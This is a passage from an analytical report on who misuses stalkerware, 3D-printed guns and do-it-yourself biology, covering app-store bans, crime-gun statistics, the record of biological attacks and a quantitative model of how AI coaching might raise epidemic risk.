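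The severity of the harm also varies. Nearly half of the victims in the Australian survey said the same person had also abused them in another way, such as by threatening them or trying to limit what they did. About 7% said the person had physically hurt them. Those victims averaged 9.6 on a 24-point scale of recent psychological distress, compared with 5.6 for the other victims. The technology may have contributed little to that difference, but the difference suggests the worst harm falls on people whose abuser would be dangerous without any app. Such an abuser has a strong personal motive and can probably turn to another method if one fails.

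### The makers, and what bans and leaks did to them

Like undressing apps, stalkerware has far fewer suppliers than users, and fewer suppliers than brands. CyberInsider reports that Cocospy and Spyic share code and are linked to the same Chinese developer, which no longer operates. About 300,000 of the records in the SpyX leak came from SpyX's clones, SpyPhone and MSafely, according to SC Media's *Nearly 2M hit by SpyX data breach*. But the industry is not a single operation. *Catch Me If You Scan*, by Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings, found no shared servers or custom code among four prominent brands, two of which published articles ranking their own products above rivals.

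Vijay and colleagues at the University of Cambridge analysed 82 app files from those four brands, dating from 2012 to 2025, to see how the makers had responded to two rules for Google's app store. In 2018 Google restricted which apps could read call logs and text messages. In 2020 it banned stalkerware and required monitoring apps to obtain consent and show a visible notice.

| Brand | What its makers did |
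|---|---|
| Cerberus | Left Google's store in 2019 and sold from their own website; returned in 2023 with a limited version but kept selling the full ones outside |
| TrackView | Lost their place in the store in late 2021; then offered a limited app there and the full one on their own website |
| mLite and mSpy | Kept mLite in the store and complied late, in one case by nearly three years; sold the more invasive mSpy outside |
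| TheTruthSpy | Stayed outside the store and ignored both rules; renamed the app PhoneParental in 2024 |

Vijay and colleagues conclude that Google's rules displaced the abusive functions without eliminating them. Their evidence is strong for these four brands but weaker for bans in general. They chose the brands partly for their recent activity, so their sample was unlikely to include any brand that the rules had put out of business.

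They also studied apps rather than customers. The versions in Google's store had lost their most invasive functions, so a buyer who wanted to read someone's messages had to find the seller's website and install an app from outside the store. That would hardly stop a determined abuser. It may have put off some casual users, but nobody has counted how many. Vijay and colleagues cite the antivirus company Avast, whose encounters with stalkerware rose by 239% between 2020 and 2023. This makes a large fall in use unlikely, although better detection could explain part of the rise.

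Legal action against makers has been rare. In 2014 an American court fined a man $500,000 for selling the StealthGenie app, and in 2021 the FTC banned SpyFone's maker and its chief executive from the surveillance business. The leaks since then involve millions of accounts with other brands, so these cases did not deter the rest of the industry.

The stalkerware companies LetMeSpy and pcTattletale closed after hackers attacked them, according to Beyond Identity's *i spy another mspy breach millions more stalkerware buyers exposed*. But mSpy, which suffered breaches in 2015, 2018 and 2024, was still releasing new versions in May 2025. Leaks are also a poor way to fight stalkerware because they can expose victims' photos and messages along with customers' names.

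Cutting off a service that stalkerware makers rely on can disable an app quickly, but not always for long. After a TechCrunch journalist contacted the company hosting part of Catwatchful's system, the site went offline on 25 June 2025 and the app stopped working. It was running again from another address the next day.

Vijay and colleagues recommend that Android show repeated warnings that cannot be dismissed when an app hides itself while collecting someone's location. The warnings would work regardless of who made the app or where the buyer got it, but they would not stop a partner who knows the password.

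## Who prints guns and who uses them in crimes

A stalkerware customer buys a finished product, but someone who wants a printed gun has to make it or know somebody who can. A 3D printer builds a solid object from a digital file by laying down thin layers of melted plastic, and most owners use theirs for toys, tools and spare parts. Reliable entry-level machines cost as little as $250, according to *Printing Violence* (2025) by Everytown, an American group that campaigns for gun control. Everytown has also gathered much of the recent data on printed guns in crime, so its figures need checking against official ones where those exist.

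In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fired one shot at a time and broke after a few. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, and newspapers warned that hijackers could carry the gun past metal detectors. *Printing Insecurity* (Walther, 2014) argued that existing arms controls covered such weapons well enough, but that governments should monitor the technology.

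Printed guns have improved. In 2020 a German designer known as JStark1809 released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun intended for people in countries with strict gun laws. It needs no parts that European law controls. Even so, a novice can't make a working gun just by downloading a file. The terrorism researcher Rueben Dass stresses that printed guns take considerable time and skill to make, and that their quality depends heavily on the maker (Dass (2024), *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*).

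### Whole guns, printed frames and conversion devices

The term "printed gun" covers several things, which seem to attract different users. The case counts below come from *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024), which reports 186 cases worldwide between 2014 and August 2023. One case could involve several types of printed gun.

| What people print | Cases | Who has most reason to want it |
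|---|---|---|
| Almost the whole gun | 14 | Hobbyists, and anyone hoping to avoid metal detectors |
| Most of a gun, finished with ordinary hardware | 64, of which 46 involved the FGC-9 | People in countries that control gun parts |
| Only the frame, finished with factory-made gun parts | 87 | Americans who want a gun without a background check or serial number |
| A device that makes a gun fire automatically | No separate count | People who already have a gun |

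Printed frames are found mainly in the United States because US law treats the frame or receiver as the gun. It is the only part that must carry a serial number, and anyone can buy the other parts without a background check. The finished weapon can perform as well as a factory-made one. Many European countries also control barrels and other parts, so printing a frame there avoids much less regulation.

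This distinction explains some apparent disagreements. A former official of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told the Washington Examiner that 3D-printed guns "are not a thing", because he had rarely come across one that was entirely printed (*Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge*). Police reports of rising numbers include guns with only a printed frame, so he and the police could both be right.

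Conversion devices, often called "switches", let a semi-automatic pistol keep firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger. Some are metal and others are printed. A converted Glock can fire at up to 1,200 rounds a minute, according to Smoking Gun's *Glock Named Top Maker of Crime Guns Recovered in U.S. Cities*. A printed gun may increase access by arming someone who couldn't otherwise get a weapon, whereas a switch increases severity by making an armed person more dangerous.

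### Designers and people who share files

Anyone can copy a design for free, so a few designers can supply many makers. *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,133 entries for printed-gun designs collected from seven websites. One name appeared on 332 entries and another on 232, together 26% of the total. Most of the other named people appeared on between one and four entries.

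Those two probably matter less than their share suggests. They mostly published variants of printed frames, and many such variants differ only in decoration. The same files also turned up on several sites, so the 2,133 entries contained only about 1,000 distinct designs. JStark1809 contributed far fewer designs, but one of them appeared in a quarter of the 186 cases.

A larger group of people tests the designers' guns before release and suggests improvements. One Reddit forum on the subject had about 74,000 members in early 2023. Everytown reports that a popular site claimed over 15,000 downloads for one semi-automatic pistol and over 11,000 for a Glock switch. We don't know how many of those people printed anything or used it in a crime.

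### Makers and sellers

Police have found very different kinds of people printing guns. In New York State in 2024, they recovered over 100 printed guns from an administrator of one of the largest sites for printed-gun designs. In Detroit, they found a 14-year-old running a gun-making business from home.

ATF's investigations suggest that sellers of homemade guns tend to be older than the people police find carrying them. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* covers 316 trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021 that involved homemade guns, whether printed or assembled from kits. About 25% of the traffickers were under 25, compared with 33% of the people found with such guns in the same years. Of the 390 traffickers whose role was known, 183 made guns themselves. Nearly a third of the traffickers whose background was known were convicted felons, but 29% had no known criminal activity.

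One seller can supply hundreds of people. A man in West Virginia sold more than 600 printed conversion devices online before his arrest in 2020. One of his customers killed two people that year in ambushes on security and police officers in California, though the court documents don't establish whether he used the device in the attacks.

Counts of recovered devices can reflect a seller's stock more than the number of users. Police submitted 11,088 machine-gun conversion devices to ATF for tracing between 2019 and 2023, and 980 of them came from North Dakota, one of the least populous states. Those 980 probably came from one or a few very large seizures rather than from nearly a thousand separate users.

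Schaufelbühl and colleagues found four offers of FGC-9s for sale in Europe, priced from €900 to €2,500. A buyer doesn't have to make the gun, but has to deal with a seller who may be a criminal or an undercover officer.

### Shooters

The evidence is thinnest for the people who fire printed guns. Of the 186 cases, 164 were seizures in which nobody was reported to have fired a printed weapon. Only eight involved a shot, including accidental shots and shots that hit nobody. Two of the eight involved ordinary guns with printed conversion devices. Schaufelbühl and colleagues suggest that people may rarely use printed guns, or that the authorities may not publicize it when they do.

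Iowa police charged a 16-year-old with attempted murder after a shooting with a printed gun. In Michigan, a man in a clown mask allegedly used one to rob several businesses, according to 3DPrint.com's *Tracking Criminal Cases Involving 3D Printed Guns Worldwide*.

Of the 92,702 homemade guns traced from 2017 to 2023, ATF links 1,692 to homicides or attempted homicides and another 4,106 to other violent crimes, about 6% in total. The most common categories were possession offences and guns "under investigation", so some of the other 94% may also have been used in violence. *Ghost Guns and Crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024), a study of Los Angeles and San Diego, noted that very little was known about which homemade guns police recover and which crimes they are connected with.

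### The share of crime guns that are printed

Everytown collected data on 349,322 guns that police in 52 US cities recovered in connection with crimes between 2020 and 2024. Twenty of the cities counted printed guns in all five years, and WBHM's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* reports that they found 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024. In New York City alone, the number rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024.

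Printed guns were still a small share of the total, probably around 1%. This is a rough estimate, because WBHM doesn't report how many guns of all kinds the 20 cities recovered. All 52 cities together averaged about 70,000 guns a year, and 325 printed guns is 0.5% of that. If the 20 cities recovered guns at the same rate per city as the rest, printed guns made up about 1.2% of their total.

The growth is also uncertain because police had more reason to look for printed guns in 2024 than in 2020, and an officer who doesn't know about printed frames may record one as an ordinary homemade gun. Better recognition could explain some of the rise, but it seems unlikely to explain a tenfold increase. Nick Suplina of Everytown told The Daily Record (*Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US*, 2025) that the growth felt very familiar from the early years of guns assembled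 from kits.

Official figures can't show who prints guns or who uses them in crimes, because ATF's report doesn't count printed guns separately. ATF improved its tracing system in August 2024 so that police could report printed guns. The report does count all suspected homemade guns submitted for tracing, which rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. The total from 2019 to 2023 was 88,425, or about 5% of all the guns ATF traced.

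Conversion devices are a bigger part of the problem than printed guns. ATF's count of the devices, which includes metal ones, rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023. Everytown (2025) reports that 28 cities recovered over 1,100 Glock switches in 2024. That is more than three times the number of printed guns recovered in its 20 cities, although the two groups of cities differ.

### Why press reports make terrorism look common

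Researchers mostly have to rely on news stories and police announcements for worldwide figures. The trade site 3DPrint.com counted 342 arrests connected with printed guns between 2013 and mid-2024, including 142 in 2023 (*3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023*, 2024). It warns that countries differ in what they publish.

One large raid can change such a total considerably. The site counted 64 arrests in the first half of 2024, 14 of them from a single operation in Marseille. Police there found seven complete printed guns and 24 ordinary ones, so printing was only part of the gang's business. Police in Quebec arrested another 13 people in June.

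The site also suggested that action taken in late 2023 might have discouraged people, because it had counted 108 arrests in the first half of that year. But New York police recovered almost four times as many printed guns in 2024 as in 2023. Journalists may instead have lost interest in a story that was no longer new.

Schaufelbühl and colleagues searched for their 186 cases with keywords in several languages and added a few from personal contacts. 3DPrint.com supplied some of their data, so the two counts don't independently confirm each other.

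Dass compiled a separate list of 165 cases from 2013 to March 2024, using news reports, academic work, police databases and social media. He classed 60% as criminal and 15%, or about 25 cases, as linked to terrorism. The 15% may overstate terrorists' share of the people who misuse printed guns, because terrorism cases get more news coverage. A neo-Nazi with a half-finished gun makes national news, and so does his trial months later. If police find a pistol with a printed frame during a traffic stop, newspapers may not report it, or may not mention the printing.

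Everytown reported 325 printed guns from 20 American cities in 2024. If Dass's list had included each of them as a separate criminal case, the terrorism share would have dropped from 15% to about 5%. Adding other years and cities would reduce it further.

The law also affects what counts as a terrorism case. News reports and court records describe 35 far-right cases worldwide between January 2017 and June 2024. In 22, people had tried to make or obtain printed weapons, but in 12 they had only the digital files. Britain had nine cases, more than any other country. British prosecutors can use terrorism law against someone for merely possessing such files if the circumstances suggest a terrorist purpose. An American with the same files and opinions might never appear in the data.

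### Hobbyists, ordinary criminals and rare attackers

Most people who print guns probably harm nobody. One forum has 74,000 members and some designs have thousands of downloads, compared with 342 known arrests in over ten years. Dass also says that most people involved are gun enthusiasts. Not every download leads to a printed gun, and many crimes go undetected, but the harmful share would still be small if there were ten times as many offenders as arrests.

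A hobbyist who perfects a gun frame for fun and posts the design online also makes it available to robbers. Everytown shows designers joking on social media when police displayed seized guns made from their files, so some clearly knew where their work was ending up.

Among people who use printed guns in crimes, ordinary criminals seem to outnumber terrorists by a wide margin. In 2021, for example, agents searched the basement of a convicted felon in Wisconsin who had been making guns at home and trading them for methamphetamine. They found a plastic pistol of the kind newspapers had feared hijackers would use. It did not set off an airport metal detector, and ATF describes the seizure as the first documented one of its kind.

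For many of these people, a printed gun probably replaces another gun. Half of the crime guns ATF traced from 2019 to 2023 had been legally bought less than three years before police recovered them, which often points to trafficking. Other crime guns are stolen. Someone who can get trafficked or stolen guns could do much the same harm without printing. Losing access to printed guns would matter more to people with few criminal contacts, such as teenagers.

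Attacks in which printing was decisive are very hard to find. The best-known candidate is the October 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, where a far-right gunman failed to get into a synagogue and then killed two people nearby. Dass calls it the first terrorist attack to use guns with printed components, but Schaufelbühl and colleagues say that early reports of partly printed guns turned out to be wrong. The attacker had made several guns largely from metal and wood, and some had printed accessories such as a grip. Even if he fired one of those, he didn't need a printer to arm himself. His weapons malfunctioned, which reduced the number of casualties.

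In all but one of about 20 far-right cases in Dass's data, police stopped the plotters before they fired a printed gun. He suggests that effective policing may explain this. Another possible explanation is that many of the plotters were far from ready. One British man convicted of encouraging terrorism had failed to print anything resembling a gun.

The most famous killing linked to gun printing came in December 2024, when a gunman shot Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Everytown describes the weapon as a homemade gun with a printed frame and silencer. An American adult with a clean record can buy a pistol in a shop, so the main advantage of printing in such a case is secrecy. That secrecy may still matter to an attacker who would give up if he had to leave his name with a dealer.

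### What printing adds where guns are easy or hard to buy

Printed guns seem to appeal most where other guns are scarce. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found about five times as many cases per person in Canada as in the United States, and three times as many in Australia. 3DPrint.com counted 107 arrests in Canada and 126 in the United States, which has more than eight times Canada's population. Part of this difference comes from the law, since many Americans can legally print a gun for themselves.

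The same pattern seems to hold within the United States. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which also campaigns against gun violence, told WBHM that printed guns were increasing fastest in the places with the strongest gun laws. New York is one of those places.

Price is one reason to print a gun. Dass estimates that an illegal gun costs about £5,000 in Europe, while printing one costs a few hundred pounds at most. He says jihadist groups have shown little interest because many of them operate in the Middle East and North Africa, where ordinary guns are easy to get. In Myanmar, rebels short of weapons have reportedly used the FGC-9 in combat.

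Strict gun laws can still reduce the number of people who get guns. A person in Britain who wants a gun must either pay thousands of pounds or spend weeks learning to make one, and may end up with one that jams. That is much harder than going to a shop. Some determined people will manage it, but someone who wants a gun after an argument in a pub probably won't. The few who succeed may then be more dangerous, on average, than typical gun buyers.

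Where guns are common, printing matters most to people whom the legal market excludes. New York police said that more than 20% of the printed guns they recovered were in the hands or homes of people under 18, according to CBS News' *Radical gun rights movement "3D2A" and 3D printers spark rapid rise*. Nationally, under-18s had only 6% of the homemade guns of all types that police traced in 2022 and 2023, counting only guns whose holder's age was known. The two figures come from different places and years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that printing especially suits teenagers, who are often comfortable with the technology and can't buy a gun in a shop.

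Some of these teenagers seem to have started almost by accident. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, said young defendants had told his office that they were watching videos of shooting games on YouTube when they came across one about making a gun. YouTube then added age restrictions at his request. This is close to what Felson and Clarke meant by opportunities that entice people into crime, although a boy who prints and assembles a gun shows more persistence than someone who types a request into Grok. Others can buy a gun from a classmate instead of making one. In Seattle, a 13-year-old got a gun from a 14-year-old who made them.

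### Laws on files, printers and kits

By July 2025, 15 US states restricted homemade guns in ways that covered printing, according to Everytown:

- Five let people make their own frames but required serial numbers, often along with a background check or a licence.
- Six banned unlicensed people from printing guns.
- Two banned all unlicensed gun-making.
- Two banned possession of frames without serial numbers.

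Some states also restricted the files. Delaware and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute them within the state, and California allowed lawsuits against people who did. Federal export rules already make it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to post such files where foreigners can download them, but people still post them.

More states have acted since. 3DPrint.com's *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* reports that Washington State passed a law in 2026 covering printed guns, their parts and the files used to print them. Colorado legislators were debating a bill on homemade guns, and New York's governor was seeking tougher penalties and limits on access to files. California sued websites that host the files. A federal appeals court found that regulating distribution of the files may not violate the Constitution, which could make such laws easier to defend.

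These measures are too recent for anyone to know whether they reduce shootings. In Australia, possessing the files is punishable by up to 14 years in prison in New South Wales and 21 in Tasmania, yet Australian police still regularly seize FGC-9s. They might have seized more without those laws, but nobody has measured that.

The best evidence on rules for untraceable guns concerns kits of nearly finished parts that a buyer can turn into a gun with little work. In August 2022 a federal rule began treating many kits as firearms, which meant serial numbers and background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. By then Polymer80, once the largest maker of kits, had closed after lawsuits and new state laws. Police in Everytown's cities recovered 43% fewer Polymer80 guns in 2024 than in 2022.

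ATF's figures are consistent with this. The number of homemade guns traced nationally grew by 41% in 2022 but by only 1% in 2023. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rule, because police were recovering fewer crime guns of all kinds by 2024, and a fall in one brand could partly mean that buyers chose another. Still, it seems likely that the rule and the lawsuits together reduced the supply of kits.

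Everytown says people who want to evade the law are now turning to printers. Some switching is plausible, since printed guns increased as kit guns declined, but it appears to have been far from complete by 2024. Police traced more than 27,000 homemade guns nationally in 2022. If Polymer80 made only a fifth of those, a 43% fall would mean about 2,300 fewer guns, compared with 325 printed guns in the 20 cities. Those cities aren't the whole country, but on these numbers printed guns did not replace most of the missing kit guns. Assembling a kit takes less equipment and skill than printing a frame, so many former customers may have given up or bought an ordinary gun.

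Paying people to hand in printed guns has worked badly at least once. One man said he received $21,000 in gift cards for printed guns and parts that had cost him about $50 in materials, and the organizers then changed the rules.

Arresting designers can slow the release of new designs, but it can't recall files that thousands of people already have. The FGC-9 is still among the most commonly seized guns of its kind, even though its designer has died. In 2026 Brazilian police arrested a student they considered a key developer and distributor of printed guns. 3DPrint.com reports that the arrest caused panic among users, who realized the police could trace them. Fear of being identified may deter hobbyists with jobs and families more than it deters gang members.

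Everytown wants manufacturers to build printers that detect gun parts and won't print them. As of July 2025, no state or federal law required this. Such a safeguard would probably stop a 14-year-old using a school printer, but it would be less of an obstacle to an engineer who builds and programs his own machines.

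## Do-it-yourself biology and the record of biological attacks

Do-it-yourself biology is biology that people do outside universities, companies and government laboratories, usually to learn, to make art or for fun. As with 3D printing, hobbyists have taken up work that only specialists used to do, and people worry about what one of them might make. A printed gun mostly lets a criminal do what another gun would have done, but an infectious disease can keep spreading without further effort from whoever released it. One person could therefore do far more harm with biology than with any of the tools discussed so far. The harm on record is small, though, and none of the best-known attacks came from a hobbyist.

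### Who does biology outside institutions

The best-known survey of amateur biologists dates from 2013, when Daniel Grushkin, Todd Kuiken and Piers Millett questioned 305 of them for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Only 8% of respondents worked exclusively at home, contrary to the popular image of a loner in a garage. The other 92% worked in shared spaces, which include community laboratories such as Genspace in New York, where members work alongside each other and can take classes. These are poor places to prepare an attack because a person at the next bench may notice something odd.

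The survey is old, and it reached only people willing to answer it. Anyone planning harm would have had good reason not to respond. The survey was also far too small to measure rare intentions. Even if all 305 respondents had been asked about harmful plans and had truthfully denied them, the true rate could have been as high as about 1%, which is thousands of times the rates that matter for epidemics.

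The best-known risky acts by amateurs mainly endangered the amateurs themselves. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits for home use, publicly injected himself with DNA meant to alter his muscles, and he later regretted the example he had set. There have also been false alarms. In 2004 police responding to the death of the artist Steve Kurtz's wife noticed laboratory equipment in his home, and the FBI investigated him. His bacteria were harmless, and a judge threw out the case in 2008.

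### How few deaths the databases record

Researchers disagree about how many biological attacks have occurred but agree that few people have died in them. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study of weapons used by non-state groups and individuals, found 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, which killed 19 people and injured 59. *From pandemics to preparedness* and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draw on different lists of incidents. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, gives a death toll for the years covered by *From pandemics to preparedness*.

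| What the list includes | Years | Incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, plots and threats with an ideological motive (Tin and colleagues) | 1990–2020 | 123 | 19 |
| Terrorist attacks (*From pandemics to preparedness*; deaths from Righetti) | 1970–2019 | 33 | 9 |
| Bioterrorism incidents (*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*) | 1972–2014 | 42 | 5 |
| Biocrimes (same source) | 1990–2015 | 24 | 1 |

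Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Tin and colleagues' database includes plots that never became attacks and leaves out crimes with no ideological motive, such as poisoning a relative for money. It also counts many toxins as biological agents. One of these, ricin, does not spread from person to person and accounts for 51 of the 123 events. Its totals imply that up to four of the 19 deaths came from events that also involved a chemical agent.

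At least 104 of the 123 biological events (85%) killed nobody. The same database attributes 965 deaths to 434 chemical events, about 2.2 per event, compared with 0.15 per biological event.

The anthrax letters of 2001 account for a large share of the recorded deaths from biological attacks. They killed five people, who make up all of the deaths on the list of 42 bioterrorism incidents, five of the nine on the list of 33 terrorist attacks, and about a quarter of the 19 counted by Tin and colleagues. This looks like the heavy tail found across terrorist attacks in general, but there are far too few deaths to estimate the tail's shape.

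### Groups, insiders and amateurs

Righetti used a later version of the same database, in which people acting alone made 48 of the 130 attempts (37%) to obtain a biological weapon. Ten of these 48 attempts succeeded in getting an agent, about the same success rate as for groups. Hurting anyone with an agent takes much more than obtaining it, and the database does not separate hobbyists from other individuals. The attackers' training and position are clearer in the best-documented cases.

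A group carried out the attack that made the most people ill. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars in the town of The Dalles with salmonella, hoping to keep residents from voting in a county election. The attack killed no one but sickened 751 people, more than twelve times as many as were injured in Tin and colleagues' 123 later events. Perhaps a dozen people were involved in the plot, including senior figures in the commune and a nurse who ran its medical services.

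Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had several trained scientists and spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, according to an estimate cited by Righetti. It tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed. After several failures with biological agents, it turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The difficulty of using biological weapons probably saved lives, but the cult was determined enough to switch to another weapon.

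The 2001 letters infected 22 people, including the five who died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, one insider with years of professional experience and authorised access carried out the deadliest of these attacks.

Another insider case involved no ideology. In 1996 twelve workers at an American laboratory fell ill after someone deliberately contaminated food with bacteria. *From pandemics to preparedness* treats the outbreak as a warning about insiders.

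The recorded harm comes from very few people, who had an organisation behind them, professional training or both. None of these attackers was a casual user or a self-taught amateur. State programmes have done more harm. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, report that Rhodesia's biological weapons programme infected thousands of people in the late 1970s and killed at least 82, more than four times Tin and colleagues' total for all non-state attackers since 1990.

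Most terrorists also have reasons to avoid using infectious diseases. Experts told Righetti that a disease could spread to the attackers' own supporters, and that bombs or shootings attract attention much more easily. These reasons might not deter some doomsday cults and people who want to reduce the human population, and a lone attacker has fewer allies to worry about.

### Laboratory accidents

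People can also release a pathogen by mistake. Manheim and Lewis collected 71 events in which people exposed themselves, others or animals to a dangerous pathogen, separating accidents from deliberate use. Accidents during research are the most common type in the public record. The people responsible usually made an error while doing their jobs, so they were neither casual users nor determined actors in the sense used here.

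One of these accidents killed far more people than the anthrax letters did, while others killed one person each:

- In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 100 people, by Manheim and Lewis's figure.
- In 1978 smallpox from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England killed one person.
- In 2004 two researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work. The disease spread to at least six other people, and the mother of one researcher died.

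A near miss in 2004–05 could have been much larger. Test kits containing an old pandemic strain of influenza went to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 in other countries, but nobody caught the virus.

The biggest and most disputed entry on the list is a strain of influenza that reappeared in 1977 and infected millions of people. Manheim and Lewis class this as an accident but say it is unclear what type of programme was behind it, and Righetti mentions it only as a potential accidental release. If it was an accident, it led to far more infections than all the others on the list combined.

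The list is certainly incomplete. Laboratories risk their funding and reputation by reporting mistakes, and a 2019 review of medical papers included only three of the 71 events. Most of the known cases are American, probably because the United States keeps better records rather than because its scientists are more careless.

Accidents require different remedies from attacks. An identity check or a refusal would not have stopped the Beijing researchers, who had permission to be there and a good reason for their work. Better training and containment might have prevented the accident, but those measures would do little against an insider who means harm and who may know the safety procedures better than anyone.

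### How Righetti's model works

Past attacks are weak evidence of what would happen if many more people could make a dangerous virus. Righetti tries to estimate how likely "lone wolves" would then be to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He defines lone wolves as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. His model excludes groups like Aum Shinrikyo, state programmes and accidents, so it covers only part of the total risk.

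The calculation has six steps:

1. Count the people in the world with a given level of training and enough money to try. The three groups are people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and others.
2. Estimate the share of each group who could make a known virus in a working laboratory with no interference from the police.
3. Estimate the share of those people who would also succeed outside such ideal conditions, without getting caught or stopped.
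4. Estimate how many of the people who remain would actually try in a given year.
5. Estimate the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%.
6. Estimate how many people the epidemic would kill. His figure is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

He then changes some of the numbers for a future AI system that coaches users in both laboratory work and planning. The laboratory threshold is met if, in a controlled trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus. The planning threshold is met if AI helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory.

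The table gives Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes them. The fourth and last rows multiply those estimates together.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| **Number able** | 20,000 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
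| Would try each year, per million able | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Expected attacks per 1,000 years** | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.3 → 10.4 |

Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the body of the report defines it as the share who succeed, and the results only make sense with that definition.

These products come to about 98,000 able people before AI and 1.13 million after. Righetti reports 89,000 and 981,000. He draws each quantity at random from a wide range 100,000 times and takes the middle result, which can differ from the result of combining the middle inputs. The yearly chance of an epidemic matches his more closely. Multiplying the expected attacks by 20% gives 0.15% before AI and 1.1% after, while he reports 0.15% and 1.05%.

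The death figures match less well. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths averages 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports about 2,000, rising to 14,000 with AI. The gap is probably because 2.5 million is an average pulled up by the worst epidemics, while the midpoint of his range on a logarithmic scale is one million. Either way, the annual figure is an average over many years, almost all with no deaths and a very few with a great many.

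### Why the risk rises less than the number of able people

With AI, the number of able people rises about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly able people are in groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try.

In Righetti's model, biology PhDs make up about a fifth of the people who could carry out an attack before AI, but they account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks. AI only doubles the number of PhDs who could carry one out. Nearly all of the people who gain the ability are science graduates or people in a third group, which covers everyone else. Even after AI makes the idea more attractive to them, Righetti assumes that a graduate with the ability is a fifth as likely to try as a PhD with the ability, and that someone in the third group is a fifteenth as likely. The average person with the ability is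 therefore less dangerous than before, but the total risk still rises because there are so many more of them.

To get the sevenfold rise, Righetti doubles the willingness of the two less trained groups, because more people might try something that AI had made easier. Without that doubling, his central figures would give a yearly chance of about 0.7%, between four and five times the original. If people in all three groups were equally likely to try, the risk would grow as fast as the number of people able to do it.

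There is little evidence for these differences in willingness. Righetti reasons that specialists are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work, and he cites Ivins as an example. He estimates the overall level of willingness from rare crimes such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. Even his highest rate, 0.3 per million a year, is lower than Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million would want to destroy civilization, though Righetti's figure is a yearly rate of attempts and Bostrom's is a share of the population.

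The model also separates determined people from those who only intend to attack. Righetti expects about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of effort to continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. He calculates that people who persist for at least a year would account for 63% of the successes among science graduates. Difficulty therefore stops most people who want to cause an epidemic, including many who make a serious effort. An AI system would add the most risk if it let people succeed before they gave up.

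The effects of ability and willingness also multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### How much the reviewers agreed

Six biosecurity experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, which were somewhat lower than Righetti's for the AI scenario. The ranges in brackets are meant to contain the true value with 90% probability.

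| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The experts expected a smaller change in ability. Their median number of able people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold.

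This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, which probably drew their answers towards his. They also disagreed with one another so much that some of their ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. The ranges with and without AI overlap, so someone pessimistic about the present can expect more risk than someone optimistic about the AI scenario.

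Righetti also considers AI that helps discover more dangerous viruses. The number of people able to cause an epidemic then stays the same, and the yearly chance of one rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach about 52,000 a year because each epidemic kills more people.

### Trials of whether AI helps novices

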